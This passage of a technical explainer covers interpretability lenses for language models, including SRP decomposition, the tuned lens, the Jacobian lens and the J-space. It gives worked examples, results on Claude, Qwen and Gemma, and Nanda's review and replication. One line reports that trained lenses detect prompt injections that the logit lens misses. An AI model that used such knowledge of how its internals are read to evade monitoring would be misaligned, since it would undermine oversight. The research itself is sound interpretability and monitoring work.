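Across all 8,009 differences, the median error was 10 per cent for SRP and 29 per cent for the nearest-neighbour fit. Coverage depends on which entries are assigned to which words. When the researchers shuffled the assignment on five Qwen and Gemma models, coverage fell from 67–78 per cent to 8–10 per cent.

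SRP is less reliable near ties than its average suggests. Its typical error was about 0.7 logits whether the true difference was large or small, so coverage was 97 per cent for the largest differences but only 23 per cent for the smallest. When one word narrowly beats another, SRP's explanation may therefore favour the wrong word. Xu's results suggest a possible reason. An autoencoder that minimises errors in the rows may poorly reproduce directions along which the vocabulary hardly varies, because they contribute little to the error, yet these directions carry much of the difference between leading candidates. Neither study tested this explanation.

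A stricter test replaces $W_U$ with the reconstructed rows and checks how often the model's top token stays the same:

| Model | Dictionary size, relative to model width | Variance in rows explained | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-8B | 32 times | 89% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 times | 86% | 90% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32 times | 89% | 75% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 16 times | 71% | 62% |
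| Gemma-4-E2B | 32 times | 83% | 33% |

For Gemma-4-E2B, the larger dictionary reproduced the rows better but the predictions much worse, keeping the top token on only 33 per cent of states. Gemma models compress large logits, but this preserves their order and so can't explain the result. A dictionary can therefore fit the rows well without explaining what a lens displays, and one has to check each model separately.

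Retraining also changes the dictionary. He and colleagues trained three dictionaries for Qwen3.5-2B from different random starting points and compared the groups of words each one associated with the two sides of a contrast, such as "bug" against "insect". Of the words that appeared in two of the dictionaries' groups, the third also contained about 75 per cent, against 49 per cent for a nearest-neighbour method. That test leaves out words found by only one of the two dictionaries. In the complete groups, only about a fifth of the words found by either of two dictionaries appeared in both, and the matched directions had cosines of only 0.31 to 0.34. The entries are useful for explaining a score within one dictionary, but the evidence doesn't show that they are the only way to divide the model's vocabulary into parts.

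### Word senses and synonyms

The logit lens gives "bug" one score whatever its meaning. He and colleagues used CoarseWSD-20 to test whether SRP's contributions distinguish meanings more generally. This dataset contains sentences with 20 ambiguous words, and each sentence is labelled with the word's intended sense. For each sense, they used the training sentences to choose the eight dictionary entries whose contributions to the word's score best distinguished that sense from the others. They then assigned each new sentence to the sense whose eight entries contributed most.

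| Model | Eight entries per sense | Eight entries chosen with shuffled labels | Every SRP contribution | The whole vector passed to $W_U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 89.9% | 40.8% | 94.7% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 92.3% | 40.7% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 42.2% | 89.2% | 92.0% |

The percentages are accuracies averaged so that rare senses count as much as common ones. The Llama-based model was tested on the 13 words that are single tokens in its vocabulary. The shuffled-label control shows that the accuracy doesn't come merely from choosing eight entries out of many. But a simple classifier that used the whole vector did slightly better than one that used every contribution, so SRP did not uncover otherwise inaccessible information. It does connect the information in the vector to recognisable groups of words.

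The method also required knowing the ambiguous word and its possible senses in advance. A person reading the top words might not have seen the ambiguous word, because its median rank was 10 in Qwen3.5-9B, 174 in Qwen3.5-2B and 1,131 in the Llama-based model.

Synonyms pose the opposite problem, since one meaning is spread over several rows. An ordinary lens reading lists "defect", "flaw" and their translations as separate results, so a change from one to another looks like a change in the model's internal state. SRP can show that the same dictionary entry contributes to all of them. He and colleagues use this to compare lenses fitted to texts in different languages, which can rank different words first for the same activation.

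## Correcting for changes between layers: the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens

Splitting a word's score into parts, as SRP does, helps only if the lens reads the activation in the right coordinates. The logit lens assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final layer (premise 3). Two later methods, the tuned lens and the Jacobian lens, drop this assumption and convert each activation into the final layer's coordinates before multiplying it by $W_U$.

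### The same direction at two depths

Suppose a model has a two-dimensional residual stream, and the rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "France" and (0, 1) for "cheese". A middle layer represents France along (0, 1). The last layer adds $(b-a,\ -a-b)$ to its input $(a, b)$, producing $(b, -a)$. When France is active at strength 1, the middle activation is (0, 1) and the final one is (1, 0), so the model outputs "France". Ignoring normalisation, the logit lens at the middle layer gives "cheese" a score of 1 and "France" a score of 0, because it applies $W_U$ directly to (0, 1), which is the output direction for cheese.

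To correct the reading, one can multiply the middle activation by a matrix that does the same as the last layer:

$$T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T\begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

"France" now scores 1 and "cheese" scores 0. In a real model the later layers aren't linear, so no matrix reproduces them exactly. The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens approximate them in different ways.

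There are reasons to expect that real transformers don't rotate the whole residual stream, but their coordinates do drift between layers. Belrose and colleagues compared layers by their covariance matrices, which measure how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The matrices tended to be less similar the further apart the layers were, and they often changed sharply at the final layer. In Pythia 12B, this pattern became visible only after the researchers removed two coordinates with very large variance that appeared at layer 4.

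How much this harms the logit lens depends on the model. On one passage, the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half the layers. It also favoured some words regardless of context. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions over many positions and compared this average with the model's average output using KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, whereas the average outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

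### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues introduced the tuned lens in 2023 to fix both problems. The logit lens treats everything that later layers add as zero, although they may add much the same vector to every activation. The tuned lens therefore adds a learned constant, $b_\ell$. It also multiplies the activation by a learned matrix, $A_\ell$, to convert its coordinates:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell).$$

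Each layer has its own affine map, given by $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$, which initially leaves the activation unchanged. Training adjusts the map over about 65 million tokens of text to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction, while the language model stays fixed. Because the target is the model's own output and not the correct next word, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts that the model hasn't learned.

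In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens and had much less bias. A map trained for one layer also worked at nearby layers with only a small loss in performance. The loss tended to be larger between layers whose covariance matrices differed more, which supports drift as the explanation for the logit lens's failures. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions that most influenced the lens's output. Removing these directions from the model's activations tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

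*Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) extends trained lenses of this kind to models with 70 billion parameters. In these models, the lenses detect some prompt injections (hostile instructions hidden in a text) that the logit lens misses.

But such a lens is trained to match the model's final output, which limits what it can show. If a middle layer represents France on the way to the answer "Paris", a lens that displays "Paris" matches the final output better than one that displays "France". Training therefore pushes the lens toward omitting the intermediate step, which is often what a researcher wants to see.

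### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the tuned lens, it uses one matrix per layer, but the matrix is computed from the model's derivatives rather than trained on its predictions.

If one coordinate of the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ increases by a tiny amount, the remaining layers turn this into a slight change in the final state at the same position and, through attention, in the final states at later positions. Each entry of the Jacobian matrix is the rate at which one coordinate of a final state changes with one coordinate of the activation. In the toy model, the Jacobian is the matrix $T$.

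A single prompt's Jacobian mixes two things, the model's general disposition to say a word and the particular use that this prompt makes of the concept. To isolate the general disposition, Gurnee and colleagues average over every position $t$, every position $t'$ at or after it, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, taken from text similar to pretraining data:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{mean}_{\text{prompts},\ t,\ t'\ge t}\ \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}.$$

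Here $h_{L,t'}$ is the final state at position $t'$. The researchers then apply the usual final steps:

$$\mathrm{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}_{\text{final}}(J_\ell h_\ell).$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Otherwise, each token's reading direction, its row of $W_U J_\ell$, differs between layers. The researchers call these directions J-lens vectors. In the toy model, the J-lens vector for "France" at the middle layer is (0, 1), the direction along which that layer represents France.

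Like the logit lens, the J-lens is a set of linear readings. It corrects for changes in coordinates between layers but does not remove interference. It also extrapolates, because the Jacobian describes the effect of a tiny change in the activation, but the lens multiplies it by the whole activation.

Fitting a J-lens requires no labels, but it takes a lot of computation. Each backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian for every layer, so a model with 4,096 dimensions needs 4,096 backward passes per prompt. For Qwen3.5-9B, a fit on 100 prompts took He and colleagues about 11 hours on a single GPU. Far fewer than 1,000 prompts may be enough, since Gurnee and colleagues found that ten gave better results than the logit and tuned lenses.

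### Finding steps that the model does not write down

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using six sets of prompts. Each prompt requires the model to work out a known single-token concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The sets cover questions that combine two facts, prompts in other languages, arithmetic with several operations, rhyming couplets, misspelled words, and passages that suggest a concept without naming it.

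For each prompt, the researchers chose in advance one position to read. They counted a concept as recovered at $k$ if it was among a lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. They plotted the share of concepts recovered against the logarithm of $k$ and took the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens always ranking the concept first would score 1. Moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 therefore raises the score as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1.

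The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-fact questions and suggestive passages, and substantial for the other four sets. The tuned lens came last. It recovered almost nothing from the suggestive passages and the couplets, where the researchers read the activation at a full stop or a line break. The next token at these positions carries little information about the concept, so training a lens to predict that token does little to help it recover the concept.

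Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a two-fact question whose hidden step is "Mars" and whose answer is "red". The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but in layers less than 58 per cent of the way through the model it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" at every layer from 38 per cent onwards. At some layers "Mars" appeared lower in its rankings, beneath predictions of the output. The researchers think that the tuned lens uses early signs of what kind of word is coming to predict the most likely word of that kind. If so, "red" at 38 per cent does not show that the model had computed the answer by then.

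The lenses rank differently when judged by how well they predict the model's output. The tuned lens was best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens was worst, and through most of the model it did worse than even the logit lens. The better lens therefore depends on whether one wants to predict the model's output or identify the information it is using internally.

Researchers don't always choose a lens accordingly. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) trains tuned lenses on three open models to look for the unspoken step in questions that require combining two facts. The model may have represented that step even if a tuned lens doesn't show it.

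### Removing and swapping lens directions

A lens can rank a concept highly even if its direction for that concept is not the one the model uses. To test for this, Gurnee and colleagues removed the activation's component along each lens's direction for the hidden concept. On two-fact questions, removing J-lens directions changed the model's output about twice as much as removing logit-lens or tuned-lens directions, as measured by KL divergence.

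They also swapped concepts. If $V$ is a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", one can find how much of each vector best accounts for the activation, exchange the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation alone:

$$c = V^{+}h, \qquad h_{\text{swapped}} = h + V(\sigma(c) - c).$$

Here $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, which finds the best-fitting amounts, and $\sigma$ swaps them. An activation with 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant" would end up with 0.5 units of "spider" and 3 of "ant". For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", this swap changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

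Across 50 two-fact questions, swapping the hidden concept along J-lens directions produced the matching new answer in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit-lens or tuned-lens directions succeeded substantially less often on all three models. Barez and colleagues describe those two lenses as primarily decoding tools, and consider it a main advantage of the J-lens that its vectors are useful for interventions. The ablation results suggest a smaller difference, since removing logit-lens directions had about half as much effect as removing J-lens directions.

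### Where the three lenses agree

| Depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | J-lens and logit lens compared | What the lenses show |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Vectors nearly at right angles | Mostly noise, with no agreement between lenses |
| 38–58% | Cosine between vectors rises from near 0 to about 0.7 | The J-lens begins to show hidden steps, the logit lens mostly does not |
| 62–92% | Readings become steadily more alike | Both show hidden steps, while the tuned lens mostly shows the output |
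| Last few layers | Nearly identical | All three show the predicted next token |

Premise 3 is therefore a good approximation in late layers. In the middle layers, the logit lens loses information that the J-lens can recover. Gurnee and colleagues still found the logit lens very useful and say it captures much of the same content as the J-lens.

In the first third of the model, the tuned lens's vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens. When the researchers removed the learned constant $b_\ell$, the two lenses made almost the same predictions. The tuned lens predicts the output better at these depths, but the improvement comes from $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input and so contains no information about a particular activation.

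It is unclear why the J-lens also fails in early layers. These layers may not yet contain anything the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a form the averaged Jacobian cannot convert. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) found a similar division into bands of layers in nine open models that process both images and text. The lens's agreement with the final prediction stayed low in early layers and rose mainly in the middle band. This finding suggests that the pattern isn't peculiar to Claude, but it is consistent with both explanations for the failure in early layers.

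### Why averaged Jacobians might find concepts

Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the work publicly. His *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* starts with how models recall facts. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a model retrieves many facts at the word "Jordan", including basketball and Chicago, before it processes the words that determine which fact is needed. Many later computations may use the concept of basketball, so it is efficient for the model to represent it along one consistent direction. In some contexts, one of those computations is saying "basketball", so the derivative of that word's later score should point roughly along the concept's direction.

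This also explains why later tokens matter. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Jordan", but it may well come soon afterwards. Nanda points out that J-lens versions that use only the present position score just slightly better than the logit lens on the six prompt sets, so most of the measured gain comes from later positions. However, Gurnee and colleagues report that the present-only version gives visibly better readings in earlier layers.

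Nanda contrasts the Jacobian with linear regression, which is close to what the tuned lens does. Regression predicts what the final layer will probably contain when an earlier layer represents basketball, so the prediction includes everything that tends to accompany basketball. The Jacobian measures which outputs would become more likely if the representation of basketball were very slightly stronger, a change too small to set off new chains of association.

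Suppose, for example, that the Mars feature is active at one position and that in 80 per cent of such texts, another position sends "red" to the output at strength 1. If "red" is never sent otherwise, a regression on the first position's activation gives Mars a coefficient of 0.8 for "red". The corresponding Jacobian entry is zero, because strengthening Mars at the first position does not change what the other position sends.

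Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, seem to contradict this contrast. They use a known result, Stein's lemma, to show that if activations follow a normal distribution and the later output $y$ is a function $f$ of the activation $h$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[J_f(h)] = \mathrm{Cov}(y, h)\,\mathrm{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

The right-hand side is the matrix that linear regression would find. Under these conditions, the J-lens would be a regression onto the average of present and future outputs.

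But neither condition holds exactly in a transformer. The output also depends on activations at other positions, which is why the two methods disagree in the Mars example. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that the activations are far from normally distributed, since a few coordinates can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues measured the resulting error in Qwen3-8B and found that it was larger in layers further from the output. They suggest this is why the J-lens fails in early layers.

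### What averaging hides

An average of matrices need not resemble any of the matrices that went into it, and Ostrow and colleagues found marked differences between average and individual Jacobians in four open models. They describe what survives the averaging with an identity for any direction $v$ of length 1:

$$\lVert J_\ell v\rVert = a(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,\rho_c(v).$$

The first factor, $a(v)$, is the average size of the effect that a small change along $v$ has on the output. The other two lie between 0 and 1. The factor $\rho_\tau$ is high if the effect stays the same at successive later positions, and $\rho_c$ is high if it is the same in different contexts. If a direction adds 1 to some output coordinate in half of all contexts and subtracts 1 in the other half, $a(v)$ is 1 but $\rho_c$ is 0, so the J-lens shows nothing, however strong the feature is.

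The J-lens favours features whose effects grow through the layers, last over many tokens and depend little on context. The topic of a document is more likely to have these properties than the part of speech of the current word. In the open models, the leading directions of the averaged Jacobian scored higher than random directions on all three factors. A word's absence from the J-lens output is therefore only weak evidence that the corresponding feature is absent.

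The average also weights position pairs very unequally. Yan and colleagues found that a small share of pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or a near neighbour, where the Jacobian mainly reflects the next token. Others involve a few positions that influence many later ones or draw on many earlier ones. Using only the top 10 to 20 per cent of positions made the lens better at showing correct hidden steps.

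*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) instead sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian separately within each, and combines the eight matrices with adjustable weights. This should preserve some effects that differ between kinds of context and would cancel in a single average.

### A replication on Qwen 3.6 27B

As part of the review, Nanda and two junior researchers worked from an advance draft of Anthropic's paper to fit a J-lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens and left out the first four tokens of each, whose activations were unusually large. They had to write new test questions, partly to suit a weaker model.

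| Prompt set | J-lens's lead over the logit lens in Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Other languages | Substantial | Replicated, for both readings and swaps |
| Misspelled words | Substantial | Replicated |
| Suggestive passages | Modest | Low scores, but related words ranked much higher than others |
| Two-fact questions | Modest | Swaps had a weak effect, and swapping the answer worked better |
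| Arithmetic | Substantial | Failed |
| Rhyming couplets | Substantial | Failed |

Nanda counts the suggestive passages as a success, because the test accepted only one answer for each. The two failures could be due to errors in the experiment or to the model's weaker abilities.

The two-fact result is harder to interpret because the direction for "Paris" may be roughly the direction for "France" plus a direction for "capital city". Replacing France with China would then directly push the output from "Paris" towards "Beijing", even if the model never used France as an intermediate step. Gurnee and colleagues tested a related possibility in Claude by swapping either the hidden concept or the answer at different depths. Swapping the hidden concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17 per cent of the model's depth, which suggests that the model uses the concept before computing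 the answer. In Qwen, swapping the answer was always at least as effective as swapping the hidden concept. Nanda thinks the questions were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris.

Nanda accepts Anthropic's main claims but expects the J-lens to miss concepts that have no single token and to produce many false positives. No one has measured the false positive rate. Errors matter more for interventions than for readings, because removing a J-lens vector removes only part of the concept, and steering with the vector also adds whatever error it contains. Nanda would therefore use the lens to suggest hypotheses about a model's behaviour and other methods to confirm them.

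The J-lens is easy to try because Neuronpedia, a website that hosts interpretability tools, offers fitted versions for 36 open models. The site warns that swaps on smaller models are easy to overdo and work better over fewer layers.

### The text used to fit a lens

He and colleagues tested whether the fitting text affects what a J-lens shows. They fitted separate lenses on 100 English, German or Chinese web texts and applied them to the same activations. At layer 26 of Qwen3.5-9B, on a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the top-ranked word was "London" with the English-fitted lens and its Chinese equivalent, 伦敦, with the Chinese-fitted lens.

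The table gives the percentage of prompts on which two J-lenses ranked different tokens first. The four columns correspond to the layers tested, which were 21, 24, 26 and 29 in Qwen3.5-9B and 22, 26, 28 and 31 in Ministral-3-8B.

| Model and fitting texts | Earliest | Second | Third | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and Chinese | 80% | 66% | 51% | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, English and German | 80% | 78% | 50% | 29% |
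| Ministral-3-8B, English and Chinese | 100% | 85% | 66% | 64% |
| Ministral-3-8B, two sets of English texts | 8% | 1% | 1% | 4% |
| Ministral-3-8B, two sets of Chinese texts | 10% | 6% | 2% | 5% |

Lenses fitted on different texts in the same language rarely disagreed, so chance differences between samples cannot explain the result on Ministral. He and colleagues did not run this control on Qwen, but tripling the number of texts barely changed the disagreement rates. Lenses fitted by ridge regression, a method related to the tuned lens, also disagreed, with the English and Chinese versions ranking different tokens first on up to 94 per cent of prompts.

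Because the J-lens is averaged over the texts used to fit it, it shows what an activation tends to make the model output in similar texts. For example, strengthening the concept of the UK's capital should raise the score of "London" in English texts and of "伦敦" in Chinese texts. The logit lens avoids this dependence because it isn't fitted to any text, but it doesn't correct for drift between layers. Gurnee and colleagues found that masking some positions or restricting their pretraining-like corpus brought no meaningful improvement, though that doesn't show that the top words stayed the same.

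### Whether models think in English

Researchers have used vocabulary projections to argue that multilingual models work partly in English. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a Chinese prompt asking for the opposite of 小 ("small"). In the middle layers, the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" alongside the Chinese answer, 大. They suggest that the model in some sense thinks in English and then translates.

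He and colleagues' results weaken this argument, because the language of the top words can depend on the text used to fit the lens. On 39 of 80 prompts in Qwen3.5-9B, the lens fitted on English text showed mostly Latin script across the tested layers, while the lens fitted on Chinese text showed mostly Chinese characters. This split was less common with 300 fitting texts than with 100, so the exact share of prompts affected may not be stable. It did not occur for digits and names that are written the same way in both languages.

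Gurnee and colleagues also intervened on the model, using the English words' J-lens vectors to swap "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer". The model's Chinese answer changed from 大 ("big") to 长 ("long"). These directions therefore affect the answer, but they may represent bigness in general rather than the English word. Nanda expects the vectors for a word and its translation to overlap substantially. He and colleagues used SRP to examine cases where the English and Chinese lenses ranked different words first. The same dictionary entry contributed most to both words' scores in 44 per cent of these cases in Qwen and about 60 per cent in Ministral.

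The rows of $W_U$ may also favour English. If English tokens have slightly longer rows, as Nanda suggests they might, their scores vary more and reach the top of a ranking more often. This would affect the logit lens too. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) used the logit lens and found that Qwen-3 shifted towards English tokens at an earlier layer than two other models, Swallow and CAT-Thinking. The paper treats this only as suggestive evidence. The method also could not distinguish Japanese from Chinese, because the two languages share many characters.

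Other models show a different mixture of languages. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) applied a J-lens to a model given English recordings and prompts. Of the top-ranked tokens that were real words, 52.6 per cent were English and 38.5 per cent Chinese. The Chinese word for music ranked first on 30 per cent of music clips but only 6 per cent of other clips, so it was not just a token that appeared everywhere. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a Chinese version of Llama appeared to reason mainly in Chinese, whatever the language of the prompt.

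These results are compatible with models that represent many concepts in a form shared between languages, which a lens then displays as words from one language or another. Testing this would require intervening on the shared directions as well as taking readings from several lenses. He and colleagues propose using activation patching to check whether the same layers support equivalent answers in different languages, but have not yet done so.

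## Features that no single word names

The Jacobian lens corrects for changes in coordinates between layers, but it still describes an activation using single vocabulary tokens. Premise 4 of the case for vocabulary projections requires each feature to have a word, or at least a recognisable group of words, that names it. One can test this by measuring how much of an activation the word directions account for and then examining the remainder, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

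### The J-space

They define the J-space of a layer as the set of activations that one can write as a sum of a few J-lens vectors with no negative amounts:

$$h = \sum_{t\in S} c_t\,v_t, \qquad c_t \ge 0, \qquad |S| \le k.$$

Here $v_t$ is the J-lens vector for token $t$, and $S$ is a set of at most $k$ tokens. The limit $k$ is somewhat arbitrary, and the researchers rarely set it above 25. They call the point in the J-space nearest to an activation that activation's J-space component.

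Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace. A subspace contains the sum of any two of its members and every multiple of each member, including negative ones. Suppose a two-dimensional layer has J-lens vectors of length 1 for "cat", "dog" and "car", pointing at 0°, 120° and 240°. With $k=1$, the J-space consists of three rays starting at zero. The sum of the cat and dog vectors points at 60°, and the negative of the cat vector points at 180°. Both lie between rays, so neither is in the J-space. With $k=2$, the J-space includes the three wedges between the rays, which cover the whole plane, so it contains every activation.

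For each set of $k$ J-lens vectors, the sums with non-negative weights form a cone, and the J-space is the union of these cones. The limit on $k$ is necessary because there are more J-lens vectors than dimensions, and they typically span the entire residual stream. Without the limit, one could write any activation as a combination of them in many ways.

In the earlier example of a pet feature at 60°, the activation is (0.5, 0.87). With $k=1$, the nearest points to it are half the cat vector and half the dog vector, which are equally close. The J-space component is one of these two points, so it accounts for only a quarter of the activation's squared length.

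One might expect the J-space to consist of the directions that the averaged Jacobian amplifies most. Ostrow and colleagues show that it doesn't. If the singular value decomposition of the averaged Jacobian has singular values $\sigma_i$, input directions $a_i$ and output directions $b_i$, then (leaving aside the final normalisation) the J-lens vector for a token with unembedding row $w_t$ is

$$v_t = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(b_i\cdot w_t)\,a_i.$$

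Each J-lens vector mixes many of the Jacobian's input directions. Even an input direction that the Jacobian amplifies strongly contributes little to a word's vector if the corresponding output direction is unrelated to that word's row of the unembedding matrix.

Gurnee and colleagues also relate the J-space to superposition. If an activation is a sparse sum of directions from a set that has more members than the activation has dimensions, the J-lens vectors would be the members of that set that correspond to tokens. How much of the set they make up is an empirical question.

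### Finding the words in an activation

There are too many sets of 25 tokens to try them all, so the researchers use gradient pursuit. Like matching pursuit, it repeatedly picks the vector with the largest positive dot product with the part of the activation that is still unexplained. After each pick, it also adjusts the strengths of all the chosen vectors in the direction that reduces the squared error fastest, keeping the strengths non-negative. It stops after choosing $k$ vectors. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts*, approximate this with orthogonal matching pursuit, which solves for the best strengths at every step.

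Suppose the J-lens vectors are (1, 0) for "cat", (0, 1) for "young" and (0.8, 0.6) for "kitten". A model adds "cat" at strength 2 and "young" at strength 1, which gives the activation (2, 1). The dot products are 2 for "cat", 1 for "young" and 2.2 for "kitten", so the method picks "kitten" first. This leaves (0.24, −0.32) unexplained. "Cat" now has a dot product of 0.24 and "young" has −0.32, so the method picks "cat" second. Solving for the best strengths gives 1.67 for "kitten" and 0.67 for "cat", which reproduces the activation exactly.

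The method describes the activation correctly, but not in the terms the model used to build it, and it never lists "young". This is the familiar problem of overlapping directions, and limiting the sum to a few words does not remove it.

### How much the words account for

To estimate how many J-lens vectors are active at once, Gurnee and colleagues increased the number of vectors in the fit, $k$, until adding another improved the fit no more than adding one from an equally large set of random directions. The median estimate was about 25 vectors in layers roughly 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the model. In the first third of the model, the number was close to zero.

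With $k$ set to the median number of active vectors in each layer, the J-lens vectors explained more of the variance in the activations than the random set did, but never by more than 10 percentage points. Most of the variance is therefore outside the J-space.

The random set matters because a large dictionary always contains some directions that happen to fit. With 4,096 dimensions and 100,000 random directions, the best 25 would by chance explain about 8 per cent of an arbitrary vector's squared length. (Those numbers are for illustration and don't describe Sonnet 4.5.)

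Twenty-five vectors also do not necessarily represent 25 concepts, because a single feature can show up as a recognisable group of words. Counting the words then overstates the number of features. When the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens showed "whale", "fish", "swimming", "submarine" and "ocean". After eight animals, it showed mostly animal words, including some that came later in the list. The researchers think the model represents the category through the vectors of its members. In lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far appeared in the lens's top 25 across all layers combined, and only one or two appeared at a single layer.

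Individual concepts have a small J-space component too. The researchers recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about" followed by a concept, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts to get a concept vector. They then split the vector into a J-space component with $k=16$ and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for a median of 6 to 7 per cent of the variance.

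This share is a total, without subtracting what random directions would explain. In the illustrative layer with 4,096 dimensions, the best 16 of 100,000 random directions would explain about 6 per cent. The size of the component is therefore weak evidence of whether the J-lens has found something real. Changing the component and observing the effect is a better test.

### Swapping the two parts of a concept

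In the first such test, the researchers asked the model to think of an item from a category such as sports and then name it. They replaced the model's chosen item with another from the same category, such as soccer with rugby, and counted how often the new item entered the model's five most likely outputs. They did this with the J-lens vectors, the J-space components of the concept vectors, and the remainders of the concept vectors.

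The second test used 90 questions that combine two facts. For each unspoken intermediate step, such as a country, the researchers built a probe by averaging activations over varied prompts that implied it. They split each probe into a J-space component, with $k=25$, and a remainder. The J-space component typically held 10 to 15 per cent of the probe's variance. A swap counted as successful if the model's most likely answer changed to the one matching the new intermediate step.

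| What the researchers swapped | New item in the top five outputs | New answer to a two-fact question ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space components | 59% | 61% |
| Remainders | 5% | 28% |
| Remainders, with the concept's J-space part held at its original value | 0% | 6% |

The last row shows whether the remainders act on their own. Later layers could use a remainder to compute the concept and then write the result into the J-space. Holding the J-space part fixed prevents this, and doing so removed most of the remainders' effect in both tests.

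A component with a small share of the variance can have a large effect because variance measures a vector's length, while the vector's effect depends on which directions later layers respond to. Suppose the J-lens vector for "rugby" is (1, 0) and the concept vector for rugby is (0.25, 0.97). The J-space component, (0.25, 0), accounts for about 6 per cent of the concept vector's squared length. The remainder, (0, 0.97), is almost four times as long but adds nothing to the "rugby" reading because it is at right angles to the J-lens vector. Later layers also seem to amplify the J-lens directions. In the middle layers, the next MLP block's output was up to about ten times as large for a J-lens vector as for a random direction of the same length.

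The first test is limited evidence for two reasons. First, the researchers rescaled all the changes to the same size, although the J-space component of a typical concept vector is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder. The test therefore compares the directions of the two parts, not their effects in ordinary use. Second, the result follows partly from the method. A J-lens vector is by definition a direction that on average raises a word's score, and pursuit leaves a remainder that overlaps little with the chosen vectors, so the remainder would be expected to have little effect on the model's tendency to say those words.

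The two-fact questions are stronger evidence because the model can succeed only by using the swapped concept to produce a different word. The remainders did better on this test, although most of their effect again depended on the J-space.

In a short forum post, Viswanath describes splitting concept vectors for words such as "secrecy" and "elephant" in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into a J-space part and a remainder, then injecting each separately. The model reported the J-space part but not the remainder. The remainder still steered the model's behaviour, and a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in free text, detected the concept in it.

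### Learned features inside and outside the J-space

A different way to estimate the coverage of words is to count features. Gurnee and colleagues used the dictionary entries of sparse autoencoders as stand-ins for features and asked how many have decoder directions close to a few J-lens vectors. They applied the J-lens to each decoder direction, which gives one score per token, and calculated the excess kurtosis of the scores:

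$$\kappa = \frac{\operatorname{mean}\big((z_t-\bar z)^4\big)}{\big(\operatorname{mean}\big((z_t-\bar z)^2\big)\big)^2} - 3.$$

The fourth power gives extreme scores a very large weight. For normally distributed scores, $\kappa$ is 0. If five of 100,000 tokens instead have scores 25 standard deviations above the mean, $\kappa$ rises to about 18.

High kurtosis alone was not enough, because features that simply trigger the next word also have it. The researchers classed a feature as an output feature and excluded it if the actual next token was among its top ten lens tokens in more than 10 per cent of its strongest activations. The share of remaining features whose kurtosis exceeded a baseline began to rise about a third of the way through the model and peaked at about 15 per cent of the dictionary.

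| Feature | Kurtosis | Words in the lens |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric constraints and ranges | 20.9 | "limits", "Limit", "lím" |
| First digit of a page range in a citation | 0.5 | Unrelated to the feature |
| Loop variable in a loop that counts down | 0.3 | Unrelated to the feature |
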